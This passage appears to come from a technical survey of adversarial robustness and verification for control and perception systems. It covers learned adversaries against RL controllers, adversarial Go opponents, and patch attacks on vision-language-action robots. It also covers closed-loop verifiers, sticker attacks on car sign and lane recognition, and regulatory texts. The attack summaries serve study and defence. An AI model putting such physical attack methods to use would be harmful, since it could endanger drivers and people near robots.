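Zhang and colleagues also prove that an adversary can lower the return by at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99, this is about 19,800 times the largest reward, whereas no two returns can differ by more than 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the change in probabilities is less than about 0.01. It motivates training for smooth policies but is too loose to certify most of them.

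Attacking a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the agent is part of the environment and the adversary's reward is −r. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network as the adversary. The attack needs no gradients from the agent. They tested it on four simulated walking and hopping robots, with an ℓ∞ limit on the change to the robot's normalised state readings. The table gives average returns over 50 runs.

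| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in action | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |

The fifth column comes from an attack that changes each action as much as possible. It does far less damage than the learned adversary, which makes Ant and HalfCheetah walk the wrong way. Measuring robustness by how far the action moves therefore overstates it, even with a good optimiser. The learned adversary is only approximately optimal, so its figures are still upper bounds on the worst-case return.

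Some of the vulnerability would remain even with a better network. Zhang and colleagues built a small grid world in which the agent looks up the best action for each cell in a table, which rules out approximation error. An adversary who could shift the observed position by one cell still repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. A policy with eight internal memory states, computed against the same adversary, earned a nearly perfect return because it could use earlier observations. In a three-state example from the 2020 paper, false observations reduce the ordinary optimal policy's return to zero, but they don't change the return of a policy that acts at random, because it ignores its observations.

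Adversarial training works for classifiers, but its simplest form failed badly for controllers. Attacking half of the training steps reduced the return on Hopper, measured without an attack, from 3,168 to 174. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation: perturbations compound over a run, and too strong an attack can make the task unsolvable, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from.

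Two other methods did better. One penalises changes in the action under perturbed observations. The other alternates between training the agent and training a learned adversary, and gives the agent a memory. The table shows the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return across six kinds of attack.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Smoothness penalty | Learned adversary, memory and penalty |
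|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Results vary a lot between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per setting and reported the one with median robustness. Measured robustness can also fall when researchers develop a new attack. With the smoothness penalty, Ant scored 3,412 under the strongest earlier attack and 2,511 under the newer learned adversary.

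### Opponents that exploit a fixed policy

Most attackers can't edit another machine's sensor readings, but they can affect those readings by acting within range of the sensors. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied this threat in *Adversarial Policies*, using games between two simulated humanoid robots. They held one player's policy fixed and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent against this victim, for less than 3% of the time steps used to train the victim.

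In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. An adversarial blocker never stood up and lay on the ground in contorted positions, yet it stopped the runner in 86%. A blocker that didn't move at all stopped the runner in less than 1% of games, so the strangeness of a fallen opponent can't explain the result.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversary, but lost 78% against the normal blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning mainly through what the runner observed, with little physical obstruction. When they retrained the runner against this adversary, it learned to cope, but a second round of the attack found a new adversary that physically obstructed the runner.

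The same approach works against programs that play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much it searches before playing. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, the opponent still won 72% of games. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Amateurs can copy this plan, and human defenders easily recognize it.

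Go has no natural ε, since an adversary may play any legal move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines whether a program makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computation it takes to train an opponent that beats it, and whether extra search during play removes the weakness. The paper tests several defences by training new adversaries against each. Where it gives a figure, the last column compares the computation used to train the adversary with that used to train the defended program.

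| Defended program | New adversary's plan | Visits | Adversary wins | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same program | ring | 4,096 | 65% | – |
| Trained on more such positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | ring | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Same program | ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

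KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits. In the "gift" plan, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot make the expected recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. The program from the nine-round defence beat all eight earlier adversaries but lost to new variants of the same idea. People see these variants as almost identical.

Changing the type of network did not help either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board directly, and ring attacks beat it too. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result for a network that mixes transformer and convolutional layers. The original adversary succeeded in 70.44% of games against a purely convolutional network and in 23.91% against the mixed one. But this test used 24 prepared openings and an adversary trained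 against KataGo. KataGo's retrained networks also defended well against that adversary, but not against a new one trained later.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and output a robot's movements. Attacks on them usually put a patterned patch or object in the camera's view. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports tests on a physical robot, with 50 trials per condition. The attack reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls. The attacker could compute the patch from just the start of a run, but needed access to some of the model's internal signals.

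Robots often have several cameras, and the arm's movement can hide an object from some of them. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object lowered the success rate by 14.3% to 18.6% when it was visible to only one camera and by 31.2% to 39.9% when it was visible to three. Cameras on the robot's wrist were more vulnerable than the one above the table.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tests a detector that compares the camera's view with the robot's sense of its own position and intervenes when they disagree. In simulation, success rates under six patch attacks were 0% to 10% without the defence and 42% to 75% with it. These attacks target the robot's policy but are not designed to fool the detector. An adaptive attack would have to do both, so 42% to 75% is an upper bound on success under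 such an attack, and the actual rates could be much lower.

Some newer robot models also predict what the camera will show next, but checking these predictions may be less reliable. *BadWAM* (2026) describes an attack that pushes the action as far off as possible while penalising any change in the prediction, so the prediction can look normal while the arm does something else.

Success rates also don't measure what happens after an attack ends. Once the errors stop in the lane example, the vehicle's distance from the centre halves at every step with k = 0.7 but keeps growing with k = 0.1. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) points out that earlier studies of recovery lacked a matched control condition. Without one, it is unclear whether a robot fails after the patch is gone because the patch was adversarial or merely because something disturbed the robot for that long.

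### Reachable sets

To prove safety, a verifier has to cover every state the system could be in. Reachability analysis does this one control period at a time:

1. Start with a set that contains all possible initial states.
2. Bound the controller's actions for every state in the set and every allowed sensor error, for example with the linear bounds that verifiers use for single networks.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the plant can reach during the next period under those actions, including the moments between two control decisions.
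4. If this set touches an unsafe state, split the initial set into smaller pieces and try again, or stop without an answer.
5. Otherwise, use the set at the end of the period as the new starting set, and repeat until the time limit of the property.

The computed set may be too large but never too small, so if it contains no unsafe states, the system is proven to avoid them. The drawback is that each step's excess becomes part of the next step's input. In the lane example with k = 0.7, ε = 0.1 and the vehicle starting between 0.9 and 1.1, a crude verifier uses interval bounds to find the ranges of 1.2x and the steering action separately, then adds them.

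| Step | True range | Range from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.12 to 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.81 |
| 3 | −0.01 to 0.26 | −1.02 to 1.27 |

The true range shrinks towards −0.14 to 0.14, but the crude range nearly doubles in width at every step and is about 218 wide after ten steps. Practical tools avoid most of this widening by expressing the action and the plant's motion as functions of the same initial state, usually polynomials with an added error term.

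### The 2026 competition for closed-loop verifiers

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of such tools, a counterpart to VNN-COMP for networks used as controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 benchmarks. Not every tool attempted every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Requirement | Outcome |
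|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | keep a safe distance for 5 s | verified |
| Cart with a rotating weight, 3 controllers | stay in a region or reach one | verified |
| Unicycle | reach a goal within 10 s | verified |
| Single pendulum | stay near upright from 0.5 to 1 s | verified |
| Attitude control | avoid an unsafe region for 3 s | verified |
| Quadrotor | reach and hold an altitude | verified by two tools |
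| Navigation, 2 controllers | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | verified |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | avoid a near miss for 10 steps | depends on the initial climb rate |
| Double pendulum, 2 controllers | stay in a region | one verified, one falsified |
| Airplane | stay in a region for 2 s | falsified |
| Spacecraft docking | keep below a speed limit for 40 s | undecided |
| Cart with a pole | be balanced from 8 to 10 s | undecided |

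For the cart-pole system, CORA found a proof after shrinking each dimension of the initial set to 40% of its size. The full problem is hard because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. The docking benchmark has a simple plant, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target.

The navigation benchmark shows how much training can help a verifier. Two networks of the same size steer the same robot, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other, the robust controller, trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach took 135 seconds for the standard controller and 22 for the robust one, and had to split the initial set into 640 and 25 pieces, respectively. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller.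 The standard controller was also safe, so much of the gain is in making the proof easier, as with certified training of classifiers.

A controller's name does not reliably predict whether it will meet its requirement. Of the two double pendulum controllers, only the one labelled "less robust" met its requirement, but the "more robust" one had to stay within a tighter region.

Timing matters too. Three tools verified the single pendulum with a controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds. Immrax assumes that the controller responds continuously, and under that assumption it found a violation. Both results can be right, because they describe different closed loops around the same network. (For attitude control, immrax's table entry reads "falsified" and the accompanying text "verified".)

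These proofs give limited evidence of robustness to an adversary. Most of the benchmarks allow uncertainty only in the initial state, with no sensor errors afterwards. The unicycle benchmark does include a disturbance, but it is at most 0.0001. In the collision avoidance benchmark, the requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools assumed a fixed rule for that choice, such as always taking the middle value. The networks are also small, with at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs.

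Progress on the benchmarks has slowed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) tested five tools on 12 benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues used the same benchmarks and report that the four returning tools solved essentially the same problems as before. The main change was speed. JuliaReach took 14 minutes on the double pendulum, down from 40.

### Lyapunov functions

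A Lyapunov function can cover all future time, whereas a reachable set covers only a few seconds. The function assigns each state a number V that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step until the system reaches the target. If such a function exists, the system must approach the target, just as a ball that keeps losing energy must come to rest.

For the lane example with k = 0.7, V(x) = |x| works. The next value is at most 0.5|x| + 0.7ε, which is smaller than |x| whenever |x| exceeds 1.4ε. From any starting point, the vehicle therefore approaches the band within 1.4ε of the centre, and it can't leave once inside. Sensor errors can keep V from reaching zero, so the certificate guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the target.

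Nobody has a general formula for the Lyapunov function V of a nonlinear plant. In 2019 Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained a neural network to represent V, together with the controller. A solver then searches a region of states for points where V does not decrease, and any it finds are added to the training data. When the solver proves that no such points exist, the certificate is valid for the largest level set of V that fits inside the region. Because the proof must cover every state in the region, not just those on sampled runs, the method has been limited to systems with few state variables.

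### Certificates for actions and for whole runs

Certificates for single actions can also guarantee the return of a whole run. If every action on an unperturbed run has a certificate for ε and chance events are the same, the perturbed agent takes the same first action, reaches the same second state, and so on, so it earns the same return. One uncertified action removes this guarantee, because the agent may then enter states for which nobody has computed certificates.

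Zhang and colleagues measured the share of actions that a verifier could certify in Atari games, with ε = 1/255. One agent, trained for robustness with PGD, kept the maximum score of 21 in Pong under a ten-step PGD attack, although the verifier could certify none of its actions. The same attack reduced an ordinary agent's score from 21 to −21. The gap between the robustness measured by attacks and the robustness that can be proved is therefore as wide here as for adversarially trained classifiers.

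Randomized smoothing can certify a whole run directly. In 2021 Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proved a version in which the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. If the noisy agent succeeds with probability p, then under attack it succeeds with probability at least

**Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)**

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and R limits the ℓ2 size of all the perturbations in the run taken together. With p = 0.95 and R = σ = 0.2, the guarantee is 74%. The proof holds even if the adversary watches the earlier noise and adapts to it. But the budget is small, since over 400 steps an adversary who spreads it evenly can change each observation by only 0.01. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) pursues guarantees of this kind for objectives that give bad outcomes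 extra weight.

### Cameras in the loop

Reachability analysis requires the set of inputs that the controller could receive from a given set of states. For a speed sensor, this is a range of numbers, but for a camera it is every picture the camera could take from any of those positions in any light, and no equation describes it. An ℓ∞ ball around one picture is a poor substitute because it contains noise patterns that no camera would record and leaves out the view from one metre to the left, which differs in almost every pixel.

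One way around this is to ignore the pixels and treat the vision network's position estimate as x + e, where e is the error. If |e| is at most ε for every picture, the bound of 1.4ε follows as before. Engineers can measure e on test pictures, but the largest error they find does not bound the error on other pictures, and an adversary will look for pictures that produce larger errors.

Sydney Katz (not the Katz of Reluplex) and colleagues took another route in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022). Their controller keeps an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis along a runway, using small grey images of 8 × 16 pixels from a camera on the wing:

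1. They collected images from a flight simulator, each with the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading.
2. They trained a generative network to produce a runway image from those two numbers and two more, which account for other variation between images.
3. They attached this generator to the front of the controller. The combined network takes four numbers instead of 128 pixels.
4. They applied existing closed-loop verification methods to the combined network.

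Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre, provided that the generator can produce every image the camera takes. They tested this condition by measuring how closely the generator could reproduce real simulator images, which supports the condition statistically but doesn't prove it. The condition also excludes most attacks. A generator trained on ordinary runway pictures won't produce one with an adversarial patch on the tarmac. A verifier could allow an extra change of up to ε in every pixel of the generated image, but this would bring back the 128 dimensions that the generator had removed.

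## Evidence from deployed perception systems and what regulators ask for

An attacker who puts a patch on a runway or a sticker on a road sign controls the object, but not the pixels that the camera records. In a digital attack, the model receives exactly the numbers that the attacker computed. Outside the computer, several things change them or limit their effect:

- Printing: a printer reproduces only some colours and blurs fine detail.
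- Lighting: sun, shade and the camera's exposure shift every brightness value.
- Distance: a sign that is 100 pixels wide at 10 metres is only 20 pixels wide at 50 metres, so most of the detail disappears.
- Viewpoint: the sign's shape in the image changes as the car approaches.
- Time: the car records many frames, and its software combines them.
- The rest of the vehicle: a map, another sensor or the driver may correct an error.

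An attacker can prepare for the first four with expectation over transformation, the averaging technique that helped break the CrossMax defence. Here the attacker averages over simulated angles and lighting instead of the defence's randomness. The last two depend on the whole system, so testing the model alone does not cover them.

### Frames, approaches and harm

Suppose a detector misses an altered stop sign in 80 of the 100 frames that a car records on its approach. The attack's success rate per frame is 80%, but whether the car misses the sign depends on what its software does with the other 20 frames. If one second of clear view is enough to register a sign, the car will probably still respond.

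System-level attack success is therefore measured separately, as the share of approaches to a sign in which the system fails to show or act on the sign when it should. The rate of harmful behaviour counts only approaches that end in something dangerous, such as driving past a stop sign without braking. Safety depends on this rate, but it is the hardest to measure because a driver or another sensor often prevents the harm.

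### Stickers on signs and lanes

The best-known early test is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which made a classifier give the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. Both figures count individual images classified by a research model, and no car was reacting to the sign.

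The result did not hold for every kind of model. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that Lu and colleagues soon tried the same attacks on leading object detectors and failed to fool them. Later attacks targeted detectors directly. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one car's system in real driving conditions.

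In the same year, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) described tests of a Tesla's driver assistance, including its lane recognition. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the lab first concluded that lane recognition "has good robustness" because it coped with broken or partly hidden markings. But three inconspicuous stickers on the road made the car steer into the opposing lane. The demonstration proves that the software of the time could fail this way, but not how often it would.

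MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* reports that Tesla called the attack unrealistic because a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time. This argument is about the rate of harmful behaviour and holds only if the driver is attentive. In making it, Tesla did not dispute the error in lane recognition.

### Four commercial cars

Tests on a single car can't show whether an attack works in general. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, therefore tested four car models from well-known brands, all from model year 2023 or 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

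The researchers used three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector. The cars' software is secret, so they computed each attack on two public research detectors, which gave six attacks per sign, and then tested these attacks on the cars. They drove past each altered sign three times and counted a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car recognised every unaltered sign.

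| Car | Sign | Remembers a sign that disappears | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | stop | no | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | stop | yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | yes | 0 of 6 |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers reported that their attacks carried over to other models in 51.6% of cases on average. Poor reproduction of the attacks probably doesn't explain the gap, because the copies reached success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% on the original research models, compared with the published 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Part of the gap arises because earlier papers mostly averaged over frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches.

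Two of the attacks worked, each in all three runs. One of them uses a method that succeeded only 18.9% of the time on other research models in its original paper, so a commercial system can also be more vulnerable than a research model.

By the binomial reasoning used earlier for random sampling, three failures in three runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 63%. They therefore don't establish a rate of zero, although Wang and colleagues argue that identical outcomes leave nothing to test statistically.

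The test conditions also favoured the cars, which drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph, so its detector has many more chances to find the sign.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts every sale by five candidate brands, but the researchers tested one model from each of four brands. Other models of the same brand may use different software, so "at least" isn't justified.

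### Hiding a sign that the car remembers

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues showed each car an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there, because they stored its type and position until they had passed that spot.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. Wang and colleagues model this by dividing the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the system to register a sign:

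**m = d / (v · t)**

where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to register a sign. If an attack works in each segment with probability f, independently of the others, then

**a real sign stays hidden with probability f^m**

**a false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m**

With f = 50% and m = 5, these are 3.1% and 96.9%. Their full formulas allow a different f at each distance.

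Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to earlier attacks on research models, measured outdoors with printed signs. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the three hiding attacks worked in 47.5% to 87.1% of frames on average, but their estimated system-level success was only 5.2% to 45.1%. One of the earlier papers also proposed an attack that creates false signs. Its per-frame success rate was about a third of that paper's hiding attack, but its estimated system-level success was 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for the hiding attack, so ranking the two by per-frame success would put them in the wrong order.

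These estimates depend heavily on t, which is known only to be at most one second. For a hiding attack with f = 90% and a 30-metre approach at 25 mph, the estimated success rate is 75% if t is one second but 0.3% if t is 0.05 seconds. Wang and colleagues average over this range. They also treat segments as independent, although the same print in the same light will tend to work in all of them or in none. If success is strongly correlated across segments, the formula underestimates how often hiding attacks succeed.

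Memory can't be the whole explanation for the failed attacks either. All six attacks failed on C1, the only car without memory, and both successful attacks were on a car that has it. Wang and colleagues call memory one possible major factor, but they couldn't isolate its effect because the systems are black boxes.

All of these attackers worked without access to the car's model. Attackers with more access may do much better, as in the patch attacks on a physical robot described earlier.

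Attackers can also interfere with the sensor itself. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and an attacker can send it false reflections. In 2025 Takami Sato and colleagues reported success rates of at least 96% for removing objects from the lidar data of a car driving at 60 km/h. The attack requires equipment that keeps a laser aimed at the moving car, whereas a sticker works without anyone present.

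### Norm limits and certificates against patches

The norm-bounded figures from earlier sections predict little about results in such tests. A sticker that covers 32 × 32 pixels changes 3,072 color values. If each changes by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 28. The largest radius in the earlier ImageNet comparison was 1, so those certificates don't cover the sticker. Attack results at 8/255 are also a poor guide, because such faint patterns may not survive printing and a change of light. A model that fails every digital test might withstand a particular printed sign that causes errors in a model with high certified accuracy.

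A patch needs a perturbation set of its own: the adversary chooses a square of limited size anywhere in the image and may give its pixels any values. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi built a certificate for this set from a vote. In simplified form it works as follows:

1. Cut the image into overlapping vertical bands, each s pixels wide, with one band starting at every column and the last ones wrapping round to the left edge.
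2. Classify each band separately, with the rest of the image hidden.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

A patch m pixels wide touches at most m + s − 1 bands of width s. The patch can switch each of those bands' votes from the leading class to the runner-up, so the label is guaranteed if the lead is greater than 2(m + s − 1). For a CIFAR-10 image with 32 bands of width 4 and a patch of width 5, the patch can change at most eight votes, so the lead must exceed 16. A vote of 26 to 6 is safe because it can only fall to 18 to 14, but a vote of 22 to 10 could become 14 to 18.

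Levine and Feizi reached 57.6% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, with 83.8% clean accuracy. In 2022 Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal instead used a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. Their method certifies an image if the classifier classifies it correctly under every pair of masks. On ImageNet it reached 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image, with 83.9% clean accuracy.

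These certificates suit physical attacks better than norm limits do. They hold whatever the patch contains, so it doesn't matter how printing and lighting change its colours. The rest of the scene still varies, so each frame needs its own certificate. The size limit is also restrictive, because a sticker that covers a tenth of a sign covers about a tenth of the sign's image at every distance. A 2% limit is therefore too small for a classifier that receives only the cropped sign. Several stickers, like those on Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign, count as one patch only if a single allowed square contains them all.

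### Attacks outside research

The clearest records of real attacks come from fraud, where attackers gain money. Besides the 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me, the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from 2022. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

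They also summarise a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing gradients, and such changes can easily exceed the usual norm limits. The 100 are not a full count, because the samples excluded any page that the classifier confidently took for harmless.

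The taxonomy lists successful evasions of several commercial malware and email filters, including those of Cylance and Proofpoint, but researchers carried them out as demonstrations. Its account of real-world evasion includes no attack on a vehicle. In 2019 Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in Tencent's report, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot Hack Raises New Self-Driving Car Concerns*.

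The absence of reports is weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because a successful attack would be hard to recognise. A car that misses a stop sign because of a sticker behaves like a car that misses it because of glare, and the driver may just brake. If investigators recognised only one successful attack in a hundred, there would still be a 5% chance of no reports after about 300 successful attacks.

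The record is even weaker evidence of robustness. Someone who wants to cause a crash can simply remove a stop sign, which works on human drivers too. Adversarial attacks may therefore be rare because few people have a reason to make them. The record does support the claim that adversarial signs have not caused visible harm on a large scale.

### What official texts ask for

As of December 2026, none of four prominent official texts requires proof that a model is robust: Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) machine learning guidance, and NIST's taxonomy.

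| Text | Status in December 2026 | Evidence of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | law, not yet applicable | neither proof nor a particular test |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | published standard | proof |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | guidance, next issue in draft | testing, with proof as an option |
| NIST taxonomy | final report, voluntary | neither; recommends strong attacks for testing defences |

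Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity and requires measures against them "where appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine learning researchers use the word robustness more broadly, whether errors have adversarial or other causes. Article 15 does not specify a norm, ε, attack or minimum accuracy. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but lets the provider choose them.

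These duties were originally due to apply to the first high-risk systems in August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). Danish Standards gives the wait for technical standards as one reason for the delay.

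Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to sign recognition in a car or software in an aircraft. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and the Act only requires future rules under those laws to take its high-risk requirements into account.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is the only one of the four devoted to proof. Its second part describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties. Following this methodology doesn't settle which property or ε is sufficient for a particular product.

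In NIST's taxonomy, which has no legal force, Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, but they do advise testing defences with strong adaptive attacks. They consider adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification the most promising defences, but warn that the first two reduce accuracy and the third scales poorly.

The aviation guidance is the most specific. In its Concept Paper of March 2024, EASA asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the system's operating conditions. It also asks them to verify that the model is robust in adverse conditions, with test cases for rare situations, inputs outside the intended conditions, and "adversarial" cases. EASA defines adversarial cases broadly, as those that don't follow from the requirements but may affect the expected behaviour,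 so an applicant need not run an optimised attack. It calls formal methods promising for this purpose, but limited for now to local evaluations.

EASA also asks applicants to check that converting a trained model for the aircraft's computer has not harmed the model's properties, and expects this check to need special techniques such as formal methods. The check addresses the rounding problem that Murray demonstrated in experiments.

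The guidance is still changing. On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and operations without a human present, and accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports plans for a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing among the evidence it expects but does not mention proof.

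The 2024 guidance also calls for recordings from which investigators can reconstruct a system's inputs and outputs before an accident. Similar recordings from cars, if they included the camera images, would help show whether a missed sign had a sticker on it.
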